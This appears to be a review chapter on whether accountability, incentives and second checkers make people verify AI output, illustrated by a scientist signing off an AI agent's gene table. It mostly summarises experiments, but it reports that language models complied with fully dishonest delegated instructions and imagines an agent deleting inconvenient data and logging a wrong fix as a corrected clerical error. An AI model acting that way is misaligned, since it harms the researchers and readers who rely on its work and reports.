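In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Sluga stresses the need for replication and asks whether the differences between process and outcome accountability are robust or depend on conditions that researchers don't yet understand. Sluga's experiments cover learning to predict from several clues, solving problems that need sudden insight, and making decisions in which people choose how much to look up. This range is sensible because a rule that helps someone look up evidence might well hinder someone trying to think of a new explanation.

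### Paying people for accuracy

Money can give people a reason to be right without requiring them to explain themselves, but it may not work the same way as accountability. Tetlock and colleagues note that people became more overconfident when a judgment was made more important to them, but less overconfident when they were held accountable.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment fairly similar to checking research data. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The workers had to accept the figure or flag it as wrong. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables, and the analysis covered the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

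Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how many figures people flagged. The incentive was small, since a worker with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best, and the kinds of error they missed make this plausible. Workers caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. A larger bonus might have made workers more attentive, but it couldn't have given them that understanding during a short task.

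The researchers also required half the workers to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a figure. These workers flagged fewer figures and let more wrong ones through. The published abstract of *Bias in the Loop* reports this as a main finding, but the same workers also raised fewer false alarms about correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but there was no difference after adjusting for workers' characteristics and time spent.

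Even when overall accuracy is the same, the type of error matters to a scientist. Checking a label she wrongly suspects takes perhaps an hour, whereas missing a swap may lead her to publish a wrong list of genes. A rule that whoever finds a problem must also fix it could therefore do harm even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. Beck and colleagues (final version, *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026) found that workers' attitudes predicted performance better than either the bonus or their demographics. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but they also flagged more correct figures, and the link between scepticism and performance is only a correlation.

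A bonus can also reward people for working without the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn was the same in all three groups.

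Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer without trying the image. They did this in 50.5% of cases with no bonus, 13.0% with the flat bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. Accuracy barely changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3% respectively. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as highly significant, using a test that gives some participants more weight than others. But they are about a tenth of a standard deviation and, with 60 people in each group, would not be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison. The same caution applies to the paper's most encouraging result, a rise in accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% with the targeted bonus on images that people usually recognise better than the AI.

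Some people also took the flat bonus without doing the work, by choosing to solve the image themselves and then entering the answer the AI had just shown them. People chose to solve the image and gave the AI's answer in 45.4% of cases with the flat bonus, against 17.3% with no bonus. Part of that increase must be honest agreement, because people who solve more images will agree with the AI more often, but several participants said openly that they had copied the AI's answer for the money. An institution that pays or praises scientists for "independent verification" should expect some of them to submit the agent's answer as their own.

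Holstein and colleagues also explain why a sensible person might accept an AI's answer while knowing that her own would probably be better. In their model, she accepts it whenever

P(AI correct) ≥ P(she is correct) − effort / (reward for a correct answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and solving an image takes effort worth 1 penny to her, the last term is 1/6. She will accept the AI's answer unless her own chance of being right is about 17 percentage points higher than the AI's. Below that threshold, the extra accuracy is worth less to her than the effort, so she can accept the AI's answer without being lazy or confused about the AI.

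### When is a check worth the signer's time?

Similar reasoning applies to a scientist who must sign off an AI's analysis. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. A purely self-interested signer checks the output when

p × d × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, and d is the chance that a check would find the error. If an error slips through, q is the chance that someone later traces it to her, and L is the loss she would then suffer, measured in hours. The check takes c hours.

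Suppose that 5% of such outputs are wrong, a check finds 60% of errors, and one in ten of the errors she misses is later traced to her. The resulting corrections and damage to her reputation would be equivalent to losing 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 500, or 1.5 hours of her time. If q, the chance that a missed error is traced to her, rises to 0.4, the check is worth 6 hours.

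Better records could raise q in this way, but only up to the share of errors that people discover, because an error has to be discovered before it can be traced to her. If people discover 40% of errors and can trace a quarter of those, q is 0.1. Perfect records would raise it to 0.4, and after that only more replication or auditing could raise it further.

Suppose the AI improves and only 1% of its outputs are wrong. With q still at 0.4, the check is worth 1.2 hours to the scientist, less than before the records were improved. Even if every error she missed were traced to her, it would be worth only 3 hours. So as the AI improves, the threat of being caught gives her less reason to check. She isn't wrong to check less when errors are rarer, but L includes only her own losses, not those of other laboratories that may spend years working on the wrong genes.

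Quick checks are much easier to justify. Comparing twelve labels with a sample sheet might take ten minutes, and even with p at 0.01 and q back at 0.1, a check that finds 60% of errors is worth 18 minutes. Making a check easier may therefore achieve more than making the signer more afraid, although d depends on the type of error. Comparing labels will catch nearly every swapped label but no mistakes in the statistics.

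The model includes only the time the signer spends checking. She would also have to act on what she found, as the workers in Beck and colleagues' study did. If repairing the analysis takes r hours, the condition becomes p × d × (q × L − r) > c. In the first example, q × L is 50 hours. A 40-hour repair reduces the value of checking from 1.5 hours to 18 minutes, and a repair longer than 50 hours gives her a selfish reason not to check at all.

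It also assumes that nobody asks about her work unless someone finds an error. Under process accountability, someone might ask how she checked a table even if the table is correct. If there is a 20% chance of that question, and having no answer would lead to embarrassment and extra work equivalent to 20 hours of her time, checking is worth another 4 hours to her. That gain doesn't shrink as the AI improves, which is probably the best argument for asking about process. But it disappears if she can make up a convincing answer, so it depends on the questioner knowing what a real check looks like.

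People don't know these probabilities, so they act on what they believe them to be. A signer may also expect to suffer less for an error if she can say she followed the AI's advice, which would lower L.

The largest omission is that many scientists would check the labels even if q were zero, because they want to know what the drug does or would be ashamed to publish something they hadn't looked at. Some of Beck and colleagues' workers, who were strangers earning £1.95, wrote to the researchers to say that they cared about the task. But an institution can't assume that its actions won't affect this motive. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues in which working with AI often improved people's performance but could also reduce their interest in the work.

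## Do people take less responsibility when an AI does part of the work?

People seem to feel less responsible for a result when a machine shares the work, and the drop is probably about as large as when another person shares it. Part of that drop is accurate, because someone working with a good automated system may contribute little to the outcome. It is much harder to say whether feeling less responsible makes people check less, because most of the relevant experiments measured feelings, blame or willingness to cheat, and almost none recorded whether anyone looked at the evidence.

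### Off-loading responsibility onto an aid

The earliest evidence comes from the flight simulation in which students had an imperfect monitoring aid. After the flights, Skitka's team asked the students whether the aid had allowed them to off-load responsibility for the gauges, and whether it had done so for the marked points on the map. Among 39 students, the combined answers had a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. (NASA's scan of the table has lost a row of figures, but the order of the rows and the report's text both support this reading.)

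Both figures are rough because there were so few students. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.66 for omission errors and from about 0.43 to 0.81 for commission errors, so off-loading may be related equally strongly to both kinds of error.

The correlations fit the idea that people make errors because they leave responsibility to the machine. Kupfer and colleagues name this diffusion of responsibility as a possible cause of automation bias. But the students answered after the flights, so their behaviour may have produced the feeling they reported, as with the pilots who said they had felt accountable. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.59. Both sets of answers may just reflect how much each student used the aid.

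The wording of the questions is also ambiguous. A driver might say that cruise control takes care of her speed and still expect to pay any speeding fine. A student could likewise have meant only that the aid was monitoring the gauges.

### How much of the outcome is the human's own doing?

If the aid was monitoring the gauges, a student who said so was correctly describing who did the work. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate the human's contribution. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives someone, from causal responsibility, that person's actual contribution to what happens. A person can have a lot of role responsibility but little causal responsibility if she lacks the authority to act, can't see how the system reached its answer, or can overrule it but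 rarely changes the outcome when she does.

Their measure uses entropy, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has none. If Y is the automation's output and Z is the final outcome, then

human causal responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the automation's output. The human's share is 0 if the output lets us predict the outcome perfectly, and 1 if it doesn't help us at all.

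Suppose an AI agent labels each gene as responding to a drug or not responding, with half the genes in each group. Before publishing the list, the scientist changes 10% of the labels in each direction. The published labels are still evenly split, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Each one has a 90% chance of matching the agent's label, so

H(Z|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is about 0.47, although she changed only a tenth of the labels. It is that high because we can't tell from the agent's output which labels she changed, so all of them are in some doubt. If she changed 1%, her share would be about 0.08.

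The measure captures how much a scientist influenced the labels, not how carefully she checked them. Suppose the agent gets 5% of the labels wrong in each direction. A scientist who finds and corrects every mistake scores 0.29, while one who changes 10% of the labels at random scores 0.47 and makes the list worse. If the agent makes no mistakes, a scientist who checks every label scores 0, as does one who never opens the file.

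Douer and Meyer apply their model to autonomous weapons and conclude that the human's share of causal responsibility is often low even when the human performs major functions. They therefore call policies that simply keep a human in the loop misleading. A sign-off has the same weakness, since a scientist who approves every table her agent produces has a causal share of zero even if she signs for them. The exact figures need caution because the model assumes that the human and the system behave consistently over time and that their characteristics are known. These are strong assumptions for an agent whose developer keeps updating it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the model, likewise describes its analysis as an initial step.

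An older measure that Douer and Meyer discuss produces a very different result for a single mistake. It defines a person's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly in what others did, that would have made that person's choice decisive. The scientist could have kept the table with the swapped labels out of the paper by refusing to approve it, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1. Douer and Meyer consider this measure unsuitable for designing systems because it is applied in hindsight to one known outcome, but an editor investigating a faulty paper is also judging one known outcome in hindsight. An author may contribute almost nothing on average and still be fully responsible, in this causal sense, for the error that got through.

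### What users and onlookers make of it

*Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* describes two experiments in which Douer and Meyer compared a model's predictions of people's responsibility with their behaviour and their own ratings. Douer and Meyer later reported that the model had predicted both.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) describes a further experiment that added onlookers. Sixty engineering students worked in pairs on a simulated factory inspection. One student, the actor, used the height of a rectangle on a screen to judge whether each item was defective, while the other watched. Defective items tended to have taller rectangles, but the heights for good and defective items overlapped, so the actor couldn't be sure.

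Each actor made 100 decisions with each of two versions of an alert system that flagged possible defects. The weaker version was about as accurate as the actor's own judgment. It caught 69% of defects and gave false alarms on 31% of good items. The better version caught 87% of defects and gave false alarms on 13% of good items. According to the model, someone who used the alerts as well as possible would have a causal share of 0.69 with the weaker version and 0.12 with the better one.

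The actors behaved much as the model predicted, and actors and observers gave similar ratings of the human's share of responsibility. When outcomes were bad, however, actors tended to blame the alert system more than their own limitations, while observers gave too little weight to what the system could do. Douer and Meyer had found a similar pattern in a factory control room, where managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified.

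So a person who feels less responsible when working with a good system isn't necessarily making excuses. Douer and Meyer warn that users who correctly feel they contribute little may interfere more than they should and make the results worse. But a scientist who contributes little to an analysis is still responsible for making sure the labels are right. Her readers, like the observers, may assume from her name on the paper that she did more than she did.

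The experiment can't show whether people with a small share stop checking. The rectangle was always on the screen, so the actors only had to decide how much weight to give it, whereas the scientist also has to decide whether to open the sample sheet.

### Sharing a selfish decision with a computer

People may also feel less guilty about a decision they share. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, tested this with 399 participants in a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the recipient has no say. The dictator could either take six units and leave the recipient one, or give them both five. Each unit was worth €2.

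Some dictators decided alone, while others shared the decision with a second person or a computer. When the decision was shared, the selfish split went through only if both chose it. Participants knew that the computer chose each option as often as a human player from an earlier round had.

Dictators rated their responsibility for the result from 0 to 100 before they learned what it was. Those who decided alone rated theirs 14 points higher than those with a human partner. Those with a computer partner rated theirs 2.35 points lower than those with a human partner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval, 8.9 points lower to 4.2 points higher). Guilt and the number of selfish choices did not differ significantly in either comparison.

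Dictators in Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment seem to have shared responsibility with a computer about as readily as with a person. In their abstract, Kirchkamp and Strobel report no treatment effect on perceived responsibility, but that result compares deciding with a computer to deciding with another person, not to deciding alone. The reported figures imply that people who decided alone felt about 16 points more responsible than people who decided with a computer, although the paper doesn't include a test of that difference. Dictators shared responsibility even though either one could block the selfish split, much as the scientist can block the gene table by refusing to approve it.

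The reported finding also changed between versions of the paper. A conference abstract by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, while the journal abstract by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) reports none. According to the 2018 paper, all sessions took place in 2016, so the change probably came from the analysis or from which comparison the abstract emphasised.

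The difference between how responsible people feel and how they act matters most for automation bias. Dictators with a human partner felt clearly less responsible than those who decided alone, but they didn't act significantly more selfishly. Each group had only about 60 active dictators, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change in behaviour. Even so, a drop in felt responsibility isn't enough to show that people acted differently.

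### Getting a machine to cheat

People are sometimes reluctant to hand a moral decision to a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2016) in which participants could delegate a decision that affected someone else. They could give it to another person or to an algorithm that reproduced earlier human behaviour, and only about 27% chose the algorithm. Onlookers also rewarded participants more for delegating to a person than to a computer, whatever the outcome.

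How explicitly people have to instruct the machine may matter more. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. People requested more cheating when they could train the machine on examples or set it a broad goal instead of telling it explicitly what to do. This happened whether or not they had chosen to delegate.

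The researchers also let people give instructions in ordinary language to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People did not always ask for more cheating from machines than from human agents. But the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions written for the particular task reduced such compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

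A scientist might never delete a mouse with inconvenient results from her data herself, but if she gives an AI agent an instruction such as "get the cleanest result you can", it might do so where a human assistant would have objected. She may suspect what the agent did and prefer not to know, because opening the log would make the deletion her own decision. Her failure to check would then have a different cause from ordinary automation bias.

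However, that is a guess about motive. Köbis and colleagues' main results concern what people requested and what the agents did, so they don't show that people cheated because they felt less responsible. They also don't show that people avoid checking honest work.

### Whose name goes on the postcard?

People can feel that a machine did the work and still take the credit. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a website with a blank field for the author's name. Each person wrote one postcard unaided, made another by editing up to 30 words of an AI draft, chose a third from three AI drafts and accepted a fourth from the AI without changes.

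Participants said the AI's texts belonged to the AI much more than the postcards they had written themselves did. But for each of the three AI methods, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, alone or with themselves. Most gave only their own name.

The form probably explains part of this. In a second experiment with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues replaced the blank field with a menu that included the AI, and 71 people named it. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the menu may not account for the whole increase. Even with the menu, feeling that a text belonged to the AI was only weakly correlated (0.24) with naming the AI.

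The same 96 people also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, although an AI had written all the texts. They felt slightly more ownership of the text when they thought an AI had written it. More people credited the human ghostwriter (79) than the AI (71). Draxler and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their test statistic of 31.92 can't be right, because these counts could give no more than 8. The preference for crediting humans is therefore less certain than reported.

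Many participants said they saw the AI as a tool, and one compared it to Word. Another said that leaving out any mention of the AI was fine as long as the person using it reviewed the text before sending it. A sign-off is supposed to guarantee roughly that kind of review, but the experiments did not record whether participants reviewed the text.

In the first experiment, people who could edit a few words felt more in control of the content than people who could only choose or accept a draft, though they did not feel significantly more ownership. This suggests that renaming the columns of the gene table could make a scientist feel more in control of an analysis she hasn't checked, without helping her find the swapped labels.

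The postcard study is weak evidence about scientific authorship. The holiday was imaginary, participants had nothing to lose from a mistake, and there were no rules on naming the AI. Journals have such rules, including one against listing an AI as an author. The finding that probably carries over is that readers can learn little from the name on a piece of work about whether that person feels they produced it.

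### Who gets the blame?

A scientist deciding whether to check an AI's work may also consider how much of the blame for an error would fall on the AI, and research gives her some reason to expect that part of it would. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave 628 people, across three studies, short stories about humans and machines in driving, medicine and the military. People blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that party was a human or a machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. If a scientist's colleagues reason the same way, she might escape some of the blame when her agent swaps the labels, unless they think that approving an unchecked table also breaks a norm.

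Other people may hold users of automation much more responsible than the users hold themselves. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible a driver, her partly automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash. They mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made her less able to avoid it. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, who carry the moral and legal responsibility when a system they could hardly control fails. A scientist with one afternoon to approve a week's worth of analysis could be in the same position.

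People don't necessarily assign credit and blame in the same way. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, while still regarding them as tools. Active assistants received more credit than blame. Older research that Kirchkamp and Strobel cite found that people who felt dissimilar to a computer took the credit for successes and blamed the computer for failures. A user and her colleagues could therefore divide responsibility for the same result quite differently.

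It is not settled whether people blame machines more than they blame other people. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it. None of this research shows what scientists expect to happen to them, which is what would affect whether they check the AI's work.

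### Feeling less responsible and checking less

*Rethinking personhood and agency*, a theoretical paper, links these feelings to automation bias, arguing that people who treat an AI as the decision-maker may feel free to follow its recommendations without scrutiny. This is plausible, but how responsible people feel doesn't always determine how carefully they check. A scientist who accepts full responsibility for the gene table may still approve it unread because she trusts the agent. Another may compare the labels even though she regards the table as the agent's work, because she wants to know whether the drug has an effect.

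An experiment therefore has to measure both feeling and checking to show a connection between them.

| Study | What people felt or judged | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Whether the aid let them off-load responsibility | Made omission and commission errors |
| Douer and Meyer, experiment with observers | The human's share of the outcome | Followed or overruled the alerts |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Their own responsibility and guilt | Chose a selfish or equal split |
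| Köbis and colleagues | Not a main measure | Requested cheating |
| Draxler and colleagues | Ownership and control of a text | Named an author |
| Meier and colleagues | How much others deserved blame | Nothing beyond giving ratings |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Whether they had checked because they felt responsible | Opened pages and chose applicants |

Only Kupfer's hiring study recorded people looking for evidence. In that study, the statement of responsibility affected the reasons people gave for checking more clearly than it affected how much they checked. A scientist's report that she felt responsible is therefore poor evidence that she opened the sample sheet.

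## Does a second human checker help?

In experiments with automated systems, two people sharing the checking usually did little or no better than one person working alone. A laboratory may therefore gain little by asking a second scientist to check the gene table in case the first approves it without opening the sample sheet. In the experiments that recorded how much each person checked, people checked less when someone else had the same job. This drop mostly disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance.

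### Why people ease off in company

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. Latané, Williams and Harkins named it in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), after two experiments in which people clapped and shouted with noticeably less effort in groups than alone, even after accounting for poor coordination. Karau and Williams's 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies found an average effect of about 0.44 standard deviations, which means the average person working alone tries harder than about two thirds of people working in a group.

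People also loaf at mental work. Skitka describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as people working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task much closer to checking.

Karau and Williams's explanation is that people work hard on a shared task only as far as they expect their own effort to bring a result they value. Someone whose effort nobody can pick out gets little credit for it and little blame for holding back. In 1981, Williams, Harkins and Latané tested whether being identifiable matters by giving people in a cheering experiment individual microphones. People shouted hard even in a group if they believed that others could always measure their individual noise, and held back even when alone if they believed that nobody ever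 could. Anonymity therefore seems to matter more than being in a group.

Karau and Williams also found more loafing when a co-worker was doing well and when people's contributions duplicated each other. A second check of a careful colleague's work meets both conditions.

### Pairs with an imperfect monitor

A second person could also be expected to help, because people often do better at simple, well-practised tasks when others are present. Skitka and her colleagues tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom flew the simulated flights alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same gauges and map, and did two-digit multiplication problems that stood in for navigation and radio duties. The researchers told both that they were responsible for monitoring. As before, the automated aid failed to announce six events and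 gave six wrong instructions.

The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The NASA report doesn't give separate averages for pairs and individuals, so a small benefit may have gone unnoticed, though a large one probably would not have. If two people working independently each missed 31% of the events, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six.

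The students in pairs may have loafed, or the multiplication may have kept the co-pilots too busy to help. The researchers didn't record where anyone looked, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

Some students were also told that they could check the aid against the other instruments, and others that they had to. A third group was told to verify everything and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half of all participants, each of the aid's instructions appeared with the word "Verify", but this prompt had no effect. Students who had to verify followed 3.31 wrong instructions on average, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 among those who merely could. Students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. The training reduced commission errors from 64% to 43% of opportunities, but did not reduce omission errors. The published abstract of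 *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reports the same pattern.

A likely reason is that a trained person can doubt a wrong instruction, but has nothing to doubt when the aid fails to report an event. Nothing flags the swapped labels either. Training about automation bias might therefore make a scientist question an agent's recommendation to drop a gene without making her open the sample sheet.

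In a parallel NASA study, which Mosier and colleagues published in 2001, automation bias also persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots. But Skitka notes that the study had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it can't show how much a second pilot helped.

### Counting each person's checks

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) directly recorded participants' checking in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, a study at the Technische Universität Berlin. The 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to click two buttons that revealed the raw readings.

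Some participants did all this alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, that only the team's performance counted, and that a check by either partner would count for both. The partners couldn't talk or see each other's screens.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112.28 of the 144 diagnoses, while those who shared the task checked 84.56 each. Partners together checked an average of 125.00, which was not significantly more than one person alone. As the 48 minutes went on, people working alone checked slightly more often and people with partners slightly less often. The two groups reported similar motivation and felt similarly liable for the task, so these feelings were again a poor guide to how much people checked.

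Expecting individual feedback seems to prevent much of this loafing. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) told some people who shared the task that the system would track each person's monitoring and report it back to them. People who shared the task without expecting feedback checked less than this group and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

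*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two more experiments with a similar design. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their combined performance was no better than one person's. People who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as those working alone, so pairs of them did better than one person.

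The feedback made people identifiable but didn't require them to justify their work, so it fell short of full accountability. A laboratory would still find it hard to copy, because the experimenters knew where the failures were and nobody in the laboratory knows which gene tables contain swapped labels. A head of department can find out whether each checker opened the sample sheet, which is useful as long as the people who open it also take in its contents.

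### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

A second human checker may not help. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board the students had examined.

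One group of students worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The robot's inspection was simulated. The marks were correct for the first 240 pictures, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects (a 15% miss rate), and students working after the robot found 3.30 (34%).

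The students working after the robot didn't appear to be slacking. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their effort and sense of responsibility. *Lean back or lean in?* suggests that people with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. It compares them with airline pilots in another study, most of whom scanned a display without noticing that the flight mode was wrong. A scientist who finds the task familiar could likewise scan both lists of labels and miss the swap.

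This explanation is plausible but unproven, since nobody measured attention. The students working alone had also searched the first 240 pictures for defects unaided, while the others saw those defects already marked, so practice may explain some of the difference. The reported p-value of 0.029 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.07. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people who filled gift bags alongside a robot or another person performed no worse than they did alone.

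The human inspection was still worthwhile. The robot missed five of 96 defects (about 5%), and students working alone missed about 20%. If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, the robot and student together missed fewer than 2%.

People can also become less careful when a human colleague has already checked the work. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second person noticed, checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

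### How much loafing cancels the gain?

If two checkers work independently and each misses a share m of the errors, both will miss m² of them. For example, if each misses 30%, together they miss 9%. For the second checker to add nothing, sharing the job would have to raise each one's miss rate to √m, or about 55% in this example.

Sharing the work therefore has to make each person much worse at checking before a second checker stops helping. In the control-room experiment by Cymek and colleagues, people working alone left about 32 of the 144 diagnoses unchecked, or 22%. Two people checking independently at that rate would together have left about seven unchecked. People working in pairs each left 59 or 60 unchecked, but only 19 went unchecked by both partners. On these averages, adding a second person gave about half the benefit expected from independent checking. The pairs' advantage over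 individuals wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment with 36 participants could easily have missed a real one.

The harm from a given amount of loafing depends on how well the checker does alone. Suppose she finds 90% of failures alone, and sharing the task reduces this by a quarter, as in Cymek's 2018 experiments. Each partner then finds 67.5%, and together they miss about 11%, slightly more than the 10% she would have missed alone. If she finds only 70% alone, the same proportional drop leaves the pair missing about 23%, which is still better than her 30%.

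Larger groups can do worse. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. The table shows one version, which assumes that a person alone misses 10% of errors, each new colleague adds 15 percentage points to everyone's miss rate, and the checkers otherwise work independently.

| People checking | Each person misses | Everyone misses |
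|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 40% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 70% | 16.8% |

The 15 points are an assumption. Five checkers are worse than one if loafing keeps increasing as the group grows, but it might well level off.

### When both people read the same AI output

The arithmetic so far assumes that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely if they both read the table the AI agent produced. Suppose that 20% of errors, including swapped labels, can't be seen in the table, and that each reader misses an eighth of the rest. Each reader then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30% of all errors, the same rate as before. But two readers now jointly miss

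0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21

or 21%, instead of 9%. Ten readers would still miss 20%, even if none of them loafed, because none of them would have any way to see the swap. One person who compares the labels with the sample sheet can catch an error that all ten would miss.

The second checker therefore needs a different source of evidence as well as a reason to try. The sample sheet would qualify, but the agent's own summary of how it matched the labels would not. Two people who rely on the sample sheet will still share any errors in it.

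### Papers with many authors

Suppose the gene table goes into a paper with five authors. The scientist who ran the agent expects the statistician to notice anything odd. The statistician never handled the tubes, so he assumes someone in the laboratory has matched the labels. The technician who filled in the sample sheet has never seen the agent's code, and the two senior authors trust the other three. Each may also feel that the agent is partly responsible. All five approve the paper, but none of them has compared the labels.

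None of the experiments described here studied coauthors, so applying their results to papers is an inference. Some conditions that encourage loafing seem common in research. Readers judge the paper as a whole, checks often leave no record, and a coauthor's reputation for care makes a second check seem unnecessary. But scientists usually care more about their results than students care about a simulated chemical plant, which should reduce loafing. Coauthors also bring different skills, so their checks needn't duplicate each other. For example, a statistician may catch an unsuitable test that a technician would miss.

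The five authors can also talk to each other, which the participants in the control-room experiment couldn't do. Any of them could ask who compared the agent's labels with the sample sheet, and if nobody did, they can do it in ten minutes. A contribution statement, the part of a paper that lists who did what, could prompt the same question if it listed individual checks.

If two people check the labels, the experiment with chemical products suggests that the second should start without seeing how well the first did. Each could separately compare the agent's labels with the sample sheet and record any mismatches before they discuss them. Both checkers would then be identifiable, and neither could rely on the other's result.

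## Can accountability make people defer to AI more?

Accountability can make people defer to an AI if they expect more blame for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly following it. This is defensive reliance. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on five radiologists, in which the effect was small. Surveys of mock jurors suggest that doctors have some reason to fear overruling an AI, but a similar survey about judges found no special penalty for judges who did so.

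### Why following can be the safer choice

Suppose the scientist with the gene table has opened the sample sheet and found the mismatch. In its log, the agent described the mismatch as a clerical error that it had corrected. If she keeps the agent's labels and they turn out to be wrong, she can point to that explanation, and her co-authors may admit that they would have accepted it too. If she restores the sheet's labels and the agent was right, she has to explain why she rejected a correct analysis that anyone can find in the log.

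Let p be the chance, in her judgment, that the agent is wrong. F is the blame she expects for following it when it is wrong, and O is the blame she expects for overruling it when it is right. If she cares only about blame, she follows the agent when

p × F < (1 − p) × O, or p < O / (O + F)

If the two kinds of blame are equal, she follows the agent whenever she thinks it is probably right, as she would if she cared only about the truth. If she would be blamed three times as much for wrongly overruling it as for wrongly following it, she follows it unless she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. She could then be 70% sure of a swap and still approve the table, knowingly risking a commission error. She could also settle the matter by checking the labels on the tubes, which the formula leaves out.

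Legal scholars have argued that accountability can make judges defer to algorithms. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes Surden's hypothetical case of a judge who releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score the judge ignored, so following the score is safer for the judge.

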